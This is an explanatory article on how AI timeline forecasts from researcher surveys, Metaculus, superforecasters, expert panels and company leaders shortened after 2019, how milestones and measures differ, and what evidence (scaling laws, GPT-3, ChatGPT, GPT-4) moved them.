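# How AI timelines shortened after 2019, and how forecasters and organizations responded

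## What is an AI timeline, and what does it mean for one to shorten?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, such as doing any office job as well as a person can. A timeline "shortens" when the expected date moves closer and "lengthens" when it moves further away. AI researchers, company heads, professional forecasters and interested amateurs all publish timelines, and charities, governments and students choosing a career use them to plan. Between 2019 and early 2025, nearly every group that publishes timelines shortened them, often by decades. Many of these timelines then lengthened during 2025 and shortened again in 2026.

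Nobody knows the date, so a serious timeline spreads probability over many dates. Suppose that at the start of 2027 a forecaster gives these chances for some milestone:

| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Chance of arrival by its end |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 5% | 5% |
| 2028 | 15% | 20% |
| 2029 | 12% | 32% |
| 2030 | 10% | 42% |
| 2031 | 8% | 50% |
| 2032–2040 | 25% | 75% |
| After 2040, or never | 25% | 100% |

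The most likely single year, the mode, is 2028. The median, the date by which the forecaster gives the milestone a 50% chance of having arrived, is the end of 2031. The 25% point falls during 2029. A reporter could accurately call any of these "the forecast". The median is well after the mode because the milestone can't arrive before today but may take many decades. Most real timelines are lopsided in this way. In early 2025, members of Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts from volunteers, gave a 25% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most cognitive work) by October 2026, a 50% chance by April 2030, and a 75% chance by April 2038.

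Confusing the mode with the median has already led newspapers to exaggerate how much a forecast lengthened. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told a detailed story of how superhuman AI might arrive. They later added a note that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later. When their research group, the AI Futures Project, published a new model, The Guardian and other papers compared the old mode with a date that the new model gave at median settings. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* compares medians instead, and shows that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 to the end of 2030 in nine months.

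A group's forecast mixes each member's own uncertainty with the disagreement between members. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the largest survey of AI researchers and found that the median respondent gave a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. But a quarter of respondents put the chance by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter above 60%. He urges writers to quote two points on the probability curve, never the median year alone.

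### Milestones

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 published researchers in late 2023 about two of the most quoted AI milestones. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when machines working without human help can do every task to a higher standard than people, and at a lower cost. Full automation of labour sets the same test for whole occupations, and arrives when people could build machines that pass it for every job. Both milestones concern what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

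In the same survey, respondents put even odds on HLMI by 2047 and on full automation of labour by 2116. One would expect the two dates to be close, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, and Grace and colleagues do not know why they are so far apart. People asked about full automation had first thought about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, which may have made automation seem harder. Some may also have had physical work or actual adoption in mind despite the wording. Adamczewski finds that the 2047 date has had far more publicity.

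The term "AGI" is even looser. The Metaculus question *When will the first general AI system be devised* requires a single system to pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to identify it as a machine, assemble a complicated model car from its parts, answer exam questions across many academic fields, and solve interview-level programming problems. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, finds this definition both too strict and too lax. Robotics lags behind, so the model car requirement could delay the forecast date until long after AI has transformed desk work. Yet a system could meet all four requirements and still be unable to do most remote jobs, because none of them tests long projects or original insight.

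The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert on the institute's panel answered 2050, while the Metaculus forecast was April 2030. The milestones and the questions differ, so the gap between these dates doesn't measure how much more sceptical the experts are. The institute asked in what year most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, assuming this happens before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Someone who gave both median answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at only 40%.

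Other milestones are broader or narrower than AGI. Transformative AI means AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution, so its date depends on factories, laws and customers as well as on AI's capabilities. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, define a much narrower milestone, the Automated Coder, as the point where a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Even one person's dates for different milestones can be years apart. Around the start of 2026, Eli Lifland, who works on the AI Futures Project's forecasts, had a median of mid-2032 for the Automated Coder and January 2035 for AGI.

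### Measures of progress

Forecasters use a few measures to connect these milestones to present-day systems. One is the time horizon, introduced by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that an AI completes with a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against reading this as the time GPT-5 can work alone, or as proof that it can do any two-hour job. The tasks are mostly self-contained software problems, and METR (2026) reports that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer use.

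The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines results on 41 benchmarks into one scale. Models score higher by doing well on harder benchmarks. A model can have a high score and still fall short of a milestone. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave the two top-scoring models real tasks from Epoch's office, and neither met the standard for an employee.

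Effective compute is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. If a new method gets the same result from half the computation, the same chips provide twice the effective compute.

Uplift is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up a person's work. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people using a newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what users of an older model achieved in eight. This is an uplift of 1.8 relative to the older model, not to working without AI. Uplift in labour differs from acceleration of research as a whole, which also depends on computing power. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) regard a 1.7-fold acceleration of overall progress as a much bigger change than a 1.7-fold increase in employees' productivity.

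### Who makes the forecasts

Published AI researchers know the technology, and a broad survey of them includes many people who aren't trying to build AGI. But only 15% of those whom Grace and colleagues contacted took part, and the respondents have no known skill at forecasting and face no penalty for a careless answer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of methods, warns that such surveys may overrepresent optimists about the field. Any such optimism has not shown up in the respondents' record so far. In 2022 they expected AI to write simple Python code only around 2027, but it could do so by 2024 at the latest.

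The heads of AI companies see the next generation of systems before anyone else does. But they also raise money on the strength of their predictions, and people who doubt that AGI is possible seldom set out to build it. 80,000 Hours judges them too optimistic in the past but among the most accurate about recent progress, so it seems fair to discount their dates without dismissing them. Their forecasts can also be vague. Anthropic has forecast "powerful AI" by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction but has to define the milestone more precisely before the forecast can be proven wrong.

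Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus have a good record on near-term political and economic events. Their members choose which questions to answer, however, and the AGI question seems to draw people with an unusual interest in AI. Superforecasters, people with top records in tournaments that score short-range predictions, mostly on world events, tend to be less interested in AI. The 33 whom one tournament asked in 2022 knew less about it, gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by the late 2040s, and made forecasts about the growth of training computation that have already proved wrong. In 2023, Samotsvety, a team of superforecasters with a deeper interest in AI, gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by about 2029. Perhaps the team's greater knowledge explains the gap, or perhaps people who already expect AI to matter are the ones who learn about it. Neither platforms nor superforecasters have much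 of a record on novel events decades away. Superforecasters are also no longer reliably more sceptical than experts. On the Forecasting Research Institute's panel in spring 2026, their median for AGI was 2047, three years before the experts' median.

That leaves the specialists who build quantitative models, such as the AI Futures Project. They state their assumptions, so others can check them and change them, which can change a forecast substantially. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing one of the 33 parameters in the AI Futures Project's model could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Specialists also form a small community. In 2021 Lifland discounted short timelines because he thought people in AI safety leaned towards them from the start. He later attributed his own move from 2038 to 2035 at least partly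 to spending time around people with shorter timelines.

### Three ways to look shorter

Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys of AI researchers, the median date for HLMI moved only from 2061 to 2060, but the wait until that date fell by about seven years, mostly because six years had passed. A median that stays still for years can also hide a real shortening, because if nothing else changes, it should move later as time passes without the milestone. If 2027 and 2028 pass without the milestone in the table above, and the forecaster learns nothing else, she has to remove the 20% she gave those years and scale up the rest. Her median then moves from the end of 2031 to the second half of 2035. Late in 2026, the Metaculus median for AGI was 15 April 2030, eleven days from where it had been in early 2025. Members had placed a quarter of the probability before October 2026, and those dates had passed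 without AGI, so with no other news the median should have moved later by some years.

A change of definition or wording can also shorten a timeline without anyone changing their mind. Grace and colleagues asked half their respondents for the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance of arriving, and the other half for the chance that it would arrive by a given year. Answers to the first question implied a 50% chance within 17 years, and answers to the second implied 34 years. The gap is even clearer in the raw answers in Adamczewski's tables. The median answer was 20 years when respondents were asked when HLMI would become 50% likely, but 30% when they were asked how likely it was within 20 years. Switching between the two forms would look like a large change in expert opinion.

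The milestone can also change partway through a series of forecasts. In the AI Futures Project's history of Kokotajlo's views, his AGI median falls from about 2050 in early 2020 to 2030 that November. The first figure is based on a probability he gave for HLMI, and the second on a remark about the "point of no return", after which human decisions can no longer alter the outcome. He may well have changed his mind a great deal that year, but we can't tell how much from those two figures. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project announced that its forecasts would from then on assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, with no slowdown by governments. Some of its forecasters had already been assuming this and others perhaps had not, so earlier figures are not strictly comparable with later ones.

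The remaining explanation for a shorter timeline is a change in belief. The clearest example is the researchers' median forecast for HLMI, which moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. The question was the same, and only about a year had passed. Even the question format that yields later dates gave a shorter wait in 2023 than the 2022 survey had given overall. The respondents were mostly different people, drawn from six publication venues instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found no notable effect from that.

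A forecaster's timeline can change even without new evidence about AI. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project moved its median for full coding automation three to five years later. *AI Futures Model* (2025) attributed more of the shift to better modelling than to new evidence. Often a shift has both kinds of cause. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because new AI models had done well, METR had revised its measure, and he now thought a time horizon of one year at 80% success would be enough, rather than the three years he had previously required.

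### Beliefs and plans

Revising a belief means adopting new probabilities, while revising a plan means changing what one does, such as moving a budget, dropping a ten-year research programme, or taking a job instead of doing a doctorate. Either can change without the other, because a plan depends on the probability at particular dates, and also on costs and other people's actions. For example, on the distribution in the table, trainees in a five-year programme that begins in January 2027 have an even chance of starting work before the milestone. Moving the last 25% from "after 2040, or never" into the years 2032 to 2040 would be a large change of belief, but it would not change the trainees' chance. A funder may also change course without revising its probabilities, because its budget has grown or a rival has entered the field.

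80,000 Hours gives the example of a plane that 30% of experts expect to explode. A sensible passenger would not board it, even though most of the experts think it is safe. Someone who prepares for early AGI for this reason need not stop when the median moves a few years later. The AI Futures Project took this position in early 2026, when it still advised people to prepare for AGI arriving soon even though its medians had lengthened. Other plans depend directly on the median. In February 2024, Kokotajlo expected to need his money within about three years, because he thought there was a 50% chance of AGI by then. Two years later, his median was the end of 2030.

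Mowshowitz (2026) wrote *Quickly, There's No Time* after timelines shortened again in November 2026. He rejects plans that need more time than 2027 allows, as well as plans that rely entirely on the crucial events happening in 2027 and have no fallback if they come later. A plan that avoids both problems should need less revision than the forecast it is based on.

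## How far have published estimates moved since 2019?

Published AI researchers moved their median date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 13 years closer between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Metaculus members' estimate for AGI moved much further, from about 50 years away in 2020 to less than four years away by late 2026. These two records are the best evidence of how far opinion has moved, because in each of them the same sort of people answered the same question several times. Most other estimates come from groups that answered only once or were asked a different question each time.

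The table below covers the main group forecasts. Only dates for the same milestone are comparable. The HLMI and full automation dates come from Grace and colleagues. 80,000 Hours collected the Metaculus figures up to February 2026, the dates for superforecasters and company leaders, and the 25% date for HLMI. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues ran a separate survey of machine learning researchers in late 2019. The "four-part test" is the Metaculus definition of AGI, which includes assembling a model car. A few cells in the last column give a 10% date instead and are labeled accordingly.

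| Source | Date asked | Sample | Milestone | Median | 25% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | 2016 | 352 AI researchers | HLMI | 2061 | – |
| Grace and colleagues | 2022 | 738 AI researchers | HLMI | 2060 | 10% by 2029 |
| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | HLMI | 2047 | about 2032 (10% by 2027) |
| Zhang and colleagues | late 2019 | machine learning researchers | every or almost every human task | 2060 | – |
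| Grace and colleagues | 2022 | 738 AI researchers | full automation of labour | 2164 | – |
| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | full automation of labour | 2116 | 10% by 2037 |
| 80,000 Hours | 2020 | Metaculus members | four-part test | about 2070 | – |
| 80,000 Hours | January 2025 | Metaculus members | four-part test | 2031 | 2027 |
| 80,000 Hours | February 2026 | Metaculus members | four-part test | 2033 | 2029 |
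| Metaculus | late 2026 | Metaculus members | four-part test | April 2030 | – |
| 80,000 Hours | 2022 | 33 superforecasters | four-part test | – | 2047 or 2048 |
| 80,000 Hours | 2023 | Samotsvety | four-part test | – | about 2029 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | expert panel | most panellists agree that AGI exists, assuming they do so before 2100 | 2050 | 2039 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | superforecasters | the same | 2047 | – |
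| 80,000 Hours | January 2025 | AI company leaders | AGI, with no clear definition | 2 to 5 years away, with no probability stated | 2026 |

### AI researchers

The HLMI dates come from a survey by AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. According to the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the questions have stayed nearly identical since 2016, so changes in the answers are unlikely to come from wording.

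The HLMI median barely moved in the first six years of this record. The median in the 2019 survey was 2060, the same as in the 2022 survey, but for a slightly easier milestone. Zhang and colleagues also resurveyed some of the 2016 respondents, whose combined median moved later, from 2062 to 2076, though the group was so small that the change could easily be chance. None of these figures suggests that researchers as a whole had shortened their timelines by the middle of 2022. The entire move to 2047 took place in the 14 months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

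The 13-year shift reflects a smaller change of opinion than its length suggests. Each respondent gives three points, such as the years by which HLMI has a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of having arrived. Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve to each person's points, average the curves, and take the year when the average reaches 50%. The averaged curve climbs slowly in the middle, so a modest rise in probability moves that year a long way. In the 2022 survey, the average reached 10% in 2029 and 50% in 2060. A straight line between those two points gives about 33% in 2047, the year when the 2023 average reached 50%. The 13-year shift therefore corresponds to roughly 17 percentage points of probability.

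The date for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier in the same period, from 2164 to 2116. This was a larger shift in years than the one for HLMI, but the expected waits shrank by similar proportions. The wait until full automation fell from 142 years to 93, and the wait until HLMI fell from about 38 years to 24, a drop of a little over a third in each case. Both shifts seem to reflect the same change in outlook, although researchers had already given very different answers to the two questions.

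The published dates for full automation from the 2016 and 2023 surveys are not directly comparable. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the 2016 survey, gives a median answer of 100 years for a 50% chance, which points to 2116, the same date as in the 2023 survey. But the 2016 figure is the median of individual answers, while the 2023 figure comes from the averaged curve. When Grace and colleagues put both surveys on the same basis, the 50% date was earlier in 2023 than in 2016, and the 10% date was later.

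The choice between the two methods matters even more for early dates. In 2016 the median respondent gave full automation a 10% chance of happening within 50 years, or by about 2066. The averaged curve from the same survey must have reached 10% before 2037, because the 2023 survey's curve reached it in 2037 and that was the later of the two dates. A minority who expect full automation very soon can bring an averaged curve to 10% almost by themselves. Adamczewski notes more generally that fitting the curves and combining them both involve judgement calls.

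Survey estimates also depend on who responds. In 2023, respondents whose first degree was from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents did, a gap nearly as large as the whole shift since 2022. A survey that reached more of them could produce an earlier estimate even if nobody had changed their mind.

Researchers' expectations for nearer milestones moved much less. The 2022 and 2023 surveys asked about the same 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry. The expected date moved earlier for 21 of them and later for 11, and the average shift was one year. In all three surveys from 2016 to 2023, the median respondent gave the same 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI.

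AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. At least one forecast did not move earlier. In 2023, researchers expected AI to take 27 years, until 2050, to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports a median of about 2054 from the December 2024 survey. The four-year difference may come from the method of averaging, but it shows no sign of shortening. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

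### Metaculus and the superforecasters

In four years, the Metaculus forecast fell from 50 years away to about five. The median then moved from 2031 in January 2025 to 2033 in February 2026, and to 15 April 2030 by late 2026. It also varies within a year (at another point in early 2025 it was April 2030), so a one-year difference between two readings means little.

The forecast wait in this series fell from 50 years in 2020 to six at the start of 2025, rose to seven in February 2026, and fell to about three and a half in late 2026. The increase during 2025 was small compared with the earlier fall. The drop during 2026 halved the wait, but made the forecast date only about three years earlier.

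It is harder to say how many people changed their minds, because anyone can join Metaculus and answer. The AGI question has nearly 2,000 forecasts, and the people who set the median now may not be the early forecasters. If people who expect AGI soon joined after ChatGPT made the subject popular, the median would have fallen even if no existing member had changed their forecast. I doubt this accounts for most of a 40-year move, but the median alone isn't enough to rule it out.

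Two groups of superforecasters used the same four-part definition as Metaculus, so their forecasts are directly comparable with those on Metaculus. The 33 superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave a 25% chance that AI would meet the definition by the late 2040s. Samotsvety gave the same chance for about 2029, roughly 18 years earlier.

Timing explains part of that gap. The tournament took place in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, while the Samotsvety forecast dates from 2023. According to 80,000 Hours, Samotsvety's 2022 forecasts gave considerably later dates, so comparing the two groups' forecasts from that year would have shown a smaller gap.

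### The expert panel of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. Its AGI question ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, and the median expert answered 2050. This is three years later than the HLMI date that researchers gave in 2023, even though HLMI includes physical work and the panel's definition of AGI does not. The wording of the question makes it unsafe to conclude from this that experts became more sceptical during two and a half years of rapid progress.

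The date of 2050 is conditional on most of the panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Leaving out the other 20% of cases makes the date earlier. For someone who gave the median answer to both questions, the overall probability reaches 50% only when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, since 80% of 62.5% is 50%. The conditional forecast was 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so interpolating linearly puts the overall median at about 2057. The same calculation moves the 25% date from 2039 to about 2042.

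Asking when panellists will agree that AGI exists pushes estimates the other way, toward later dates. The definition covers every mainly non-physical occupation, so a panellist who can name one profession where AI still falls short has grounds to say that AGI has not arrived. A majority might well take years to agree that it has. Someone who expects AGI in 2040 and then five years of argument about it should answer 2045. How long a delay panellists had in mind is unknown, so there is no way to correct for it as there is for the condition. Some of the missing 20% may also represent outcomes in which AGI exists but the panel has not yet agreed that it does.

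An earlier result from the same panel shows how much wording can matter, and it is too doubtful to use as a forecast of AGI. *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the panel, reports that the average expert gave a 23% chance to "rapid" progress by 2030. In that scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer, writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and develops new cures for cancer on its own. Such an AI would surely be close to AGI, yet the panel's median answers from spring 2026 imply only about a 20% chance that the panel will agree AGI exists by 2039. The two figures are hard to reconcile. If "average" refers to a mean, a few very high answers could have raised it well above the median. A commenter on the post also argues that it misreports the answers to this question.

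Unlike most of the other sources, LEAP asked a large group of people the same question twice. The question was about the impact of AI by 2040, not the date of AGI. It used a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which credit cards are at level 7 (a "technology of the decade"), electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

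These shifts are modest for nine months in which AI advanced quickly. About three quarters of the participants stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% moved up and 11% moved down by more than a level. The clearest movement was among superforecasters, whose most common choice went from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century".

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by about 2047. On the LEAP question, their median was 2047, also with an 80% chance of agreement, which implies a roughly 40% chance by that year. The increase is in the expected direction, but I would not put much weight on its size because the people, the milestone and the question all differ.

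### Company leaders

In April 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues noted that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, or by 2030 at the latest. 80,000 Hours describes the range as two to five years. It thinks the leaders had recently shortened their estimates, and it puts their chance of AGI by 2026 at 25%.

Such statements are difficult to turn into a record like the ones above because the leaders answer different interviewers, seldom attach a probability, and mean different things by AGI. The date implied by a phrase such as "within five years" also depends on when it is said. Someone who used it in 2020 and again in 2025 would have moved the latest date they predicted from 2025 to 2030, though their forecast would appear unchanged.

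The evidence about the people who work for them is better. For *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) surveyed Anthropic staff and US adults. Among staff, 91% expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. The gap was even wider for people's own jobs. More than half of staff think AI will be capable of at least four fifths of their current work by 2030, compared with 5% of US workers. Some of this second gap may reflect a real difference between jobs rather than a disagreement about AI, because much of Anthropic's work is the kind of computer work at which AI is strongest.

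### Who moved most, and who still disagrees

Metaculus members shortened their expected wait by the largest proportion, more than 90%, and their date is now about 40 years earlier than it was in 2020. Researchers moved their date for full automation of labour 48 years earlier, but this shortened their expected wait by only about a third. They moved their HLMI date 13 years earlier, with nearly all of that change coming in a little over a year. Samotsvety clearly shortened its forecast between 2022 and 2023. The tournament's superforecasters have not given a second answer to the same question, and company leaders gave almost no early estimates to compare with later ones.

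The groups' estimates were still far apart in 2026. The Metaculus median was 2030 and the LEAP experts' median was 2050, or nearer 2057 without the condition. Physical work cannot explain why the LEAP date is later, because the Metaculus definition includes some physical work and the LEAP definition excludes it. The LEAP definition is broader, which might explain a good part of the gap. It covers every mainly non-physical occupation, while the four Metaculus tests check only a few skills.

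Experts and superforecasters were much closer together on a narrow LEAP question, which asked when AI would complete software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, with 80% success. The median superforecaster answered 2028 and the median expert 2030, while the public's median was 2037. This suggests that the long-range disagreement between experts and superforecasters is less about measurable progress in the next few years than about how far that progress will carry over to the rest of the work people do.

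Experts also differ widely, which a median doesn't show. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that in 2025 one quarter of LEAP's experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave 30%. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. The interviewees disagreed about timelines, and those in universities were more sceptical of explosive AI self-improvement than those at the leading AI companies.

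Many researchers may not realise how much their forecasts differ. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, individual forecasts for when HLMI would exist ranged from the next few years to centuries away. Yet only 10% of the respondents asked said they disagreed "a lot" with the typical AI researcher about the timing.

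## What evidence shortened timelines between 2020 and early 2025?

AI researchers had barely changed their HLMI forecasts by mid-2022, although several results now cited as evidence for short timelines were already public. They revised their forecasts substantially over the next 14 months. The best-known event of that period was the launch of ChatGPT, from which specialists learned little new. The 2023 revisions were therefore based partly on evidence that was new that year and partly on evidence that had been available since 2020.

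### Scaling laws and GPT-3

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge collection of text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of very different sizes at OpenAI and found that the loss falls along a smooth curve called a power law. When a developer spends training computation C as efficiently as possible, the loss is

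L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

where C₀ is a constant fitted to the data. Ten times the computation lowers the loss by about 11%, wherever on the curve the developer starts. Halving the loss takes about a million times the computation, because 2 to the power of 20 is about a million. Similar laws hold for the amount of training text and for the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by 5%.

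These returns diminish steeply, but a company could now estimate them before paying for them. Changing the model's proportions fortyfold changed the loss only slightly. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trend ending at the largest scales they tested, though they noted that it must flatten eventually. Their formulas imply that a tenfold increase in budget is best spent on a model about five times larger and only about twice as much text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) connects this advice with the decision to build very large models such as GPT-3.

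A formula for loss doesn't predict what a model will be able to do. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) provided evidence about that by introducing GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of its type. The loss stayed close to the power law over another hundredfold increase in computation. GPT-3 could also do many tasks with only 10 to 100 examples in its prompt, whereas earlier models typically needed further training on thousands of labelled examples of each task. Prompted with such examples, it correctly answered 71% of a set of trivia questions, more than any specially trained model had managed without looking things up.

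Shortly before the GPT-3 paper, researchers pointed out that doubling a model's size added only 1.5 percentage points on a test of predicting the last word of a passage. They argued that continuing to add hardware and data was "not the path forward". Brown and colleagues replied that GPT-3 beat the previous record on that test by 8 points when given no examples of the task and by 18 points when given some.

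GPT-3 still left room for doubt, because it did poorly on some reading comprehension tests and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. According to *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of research on language models, GPT-3 could add two- and three-digit numbers but struggled with large ones, and models generally did better with numbers that appear often in text. A sceptic could reasonably suspect that much of what else GPT-3 could do also came from memorized text.

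The computer scientist Scott Aaronson is one of the few people on record as having changed their minds at this stage. In 2009 he said superhuman AI might plausibly take thousands of years. In *On being wrong about AI*, written in December 2023, he recalls that he "updated, hard" sometime during the pandemic, once he saw the empirical case, and later took a job at OpenAI. He gives no new date for superhuman AI. Commenters on his blog told him that GPT-3 was no different from ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot. In a reply to the post, Misha Belkin recalled that learning theory as people understood it in 2010 had suggested such progress "should have been impossible" with any method in the foreseeable future.

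Training ever larger models to predict text eventually brought diminishing returns. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, Wiblin (2026) describes how companies then put more computation into training models to be helpful, and later into training them to reason. The 2020 formula doesn't cover either kind of training.

### Mathematics and reasoning in 2022

Mathematics seemed to be a lasting weakness of language models. *Language Model Behavior* cites early results of under 10% on competition problems, even after extra training on mathematics. In 2022 researchers found that models did much better if the prompt included examples with the intermediate steps written out, a method called chain-of-thought prompting. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook with later updates, notes that just adding "Let's think step by step" also produced decent reasoning. In mid-2022 Google's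 Minerva, a language model further trained on scientific text, solved about half of a standard set of competition problems, far more than entrants in a forecasting contest had expected.

Chain-of-thought prompting showed that existing models could already solve some problems they had failed in earlier tests. This weakened the belief that language models could only imitate the surface of text, and it gave forecasters a reason to treat any measured score as a lower limit on a model's ability. Yet the 2022 survey of AI researchers, conducted after the first chain-of-thought results, shows no sign that researchers had changed their expectations.

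Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, was working at Google in 2022 when its new language model, PaLM, was able to explain why a joke was funny. Information Age's *Geoffrey Hinton realised mankind was history when AI got the joke* reports that he later named this as a turning point. CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI understanding* quotes him telling an interviewer that he had long treated explaining a joke as a test of whether a machine really understood. He did not announce a change of mind until the spring of 2023.

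### ChatGPT, GPT-4 and two public reversals

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. In February 2023, according to Time (2023), Hinton had a "slow eureka moment". He had always believed that the brain was better than the machines he and others were building, but he now thought the machines might already be better, just smaller. GPT-4 can't have been the original cause, since it hadn't launched yet.

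Geoffrey Hinton's timeline clearly shortened, but his new forecast is easier to pin down than his old one, so the size of the change depends on which recollection of the old one is used. In March he told CBS that he used to expect general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years and now thought it might take 20 years or less, as the University of Toronto reported. By May, he was giving his old estimate as "30 to 50 years or even longer", in an interview quoted in Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers*. Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers* gives his tentative new range as 5 to 20 years.

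Besides the abilities of the chatbots, Hinton cited how quickly digital models can share knowledge. At a conference covered in Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, he explained that many copies of a model can run at once and immediately share what any one of them learns, while a person who has learned quantum mechanics needs a long time to teach it. Researchers had known for decades that they could copy a neural network, but Hinton began to give this fact weight only when the networks knew enough for copying to matter.

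Hinton also suggested that AI models might have a much better learning algorithm than the brain. *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared* (Hamilton, 2023) reports his estimate that the technology behind ChatGPT has up to a trillion connections, against 100 trillion in a brain, although GPT-4 holds hundreds of times more knowledge than any one person. This is the weakest part of his case, because GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and its successors may hold more knowledge than a person simply because they trained on more text. Hinton replies that trained models can also learn new things quickly.

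Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 award with Hinton, has given the fullest account of why he changed his forecast. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he writes that he used to think human-level AI was "decades to centuries away". When he first tried ChatGPT, he looked for failures and found some. Within a month or two, he had concluded that the best systems had more or less mastered language, which he calls "completely unexpected, for me and many others". GPT-4 was then visibly better at deliberate, step-by-step reasoning. Bengio's new estimate, with 90% confidence, was that human-level AI was 5 to 20 years away.

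GPT-4 mattered to Bengio because he believed its design had probably not changed fundamentally from earlier models. He had argued in his papers that deliberate reasoning needed ingredients that existing models lacked. If more computation and better data could supply some of them without a new design, the expected wait for advanced AI would be much shorter. This inference rests on a guess, because OpenAI kept GPT-4's design secret. Bengio also had a private reason to shorten his timeline, as he had spent over two years on a new training method that he thought might close the remaining gap.

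ChatGPT was a modest technical step from models that specialists had been using, and most of its underlying abilities came from a line of models more than two years old. Specialists did learn something from the further training that OpenAI had given it to follow instructions. Wiblin recalls that the effect of this kind of training carried over "shockingly well" to almost everything users asked for. But for many researchers, the main change was probably that they and everyone around them now used such a model every day.

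GPT-4 was a real advance, but the 2022 and 2023 surveys can't show how much researchers were responding to its new abilities and how much they were responding late to older ones. GPT-4 was weak at independent work by present standards. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) gives it a 50% time horizon of 4 minutes, compared with more than two hours for GPT-5.

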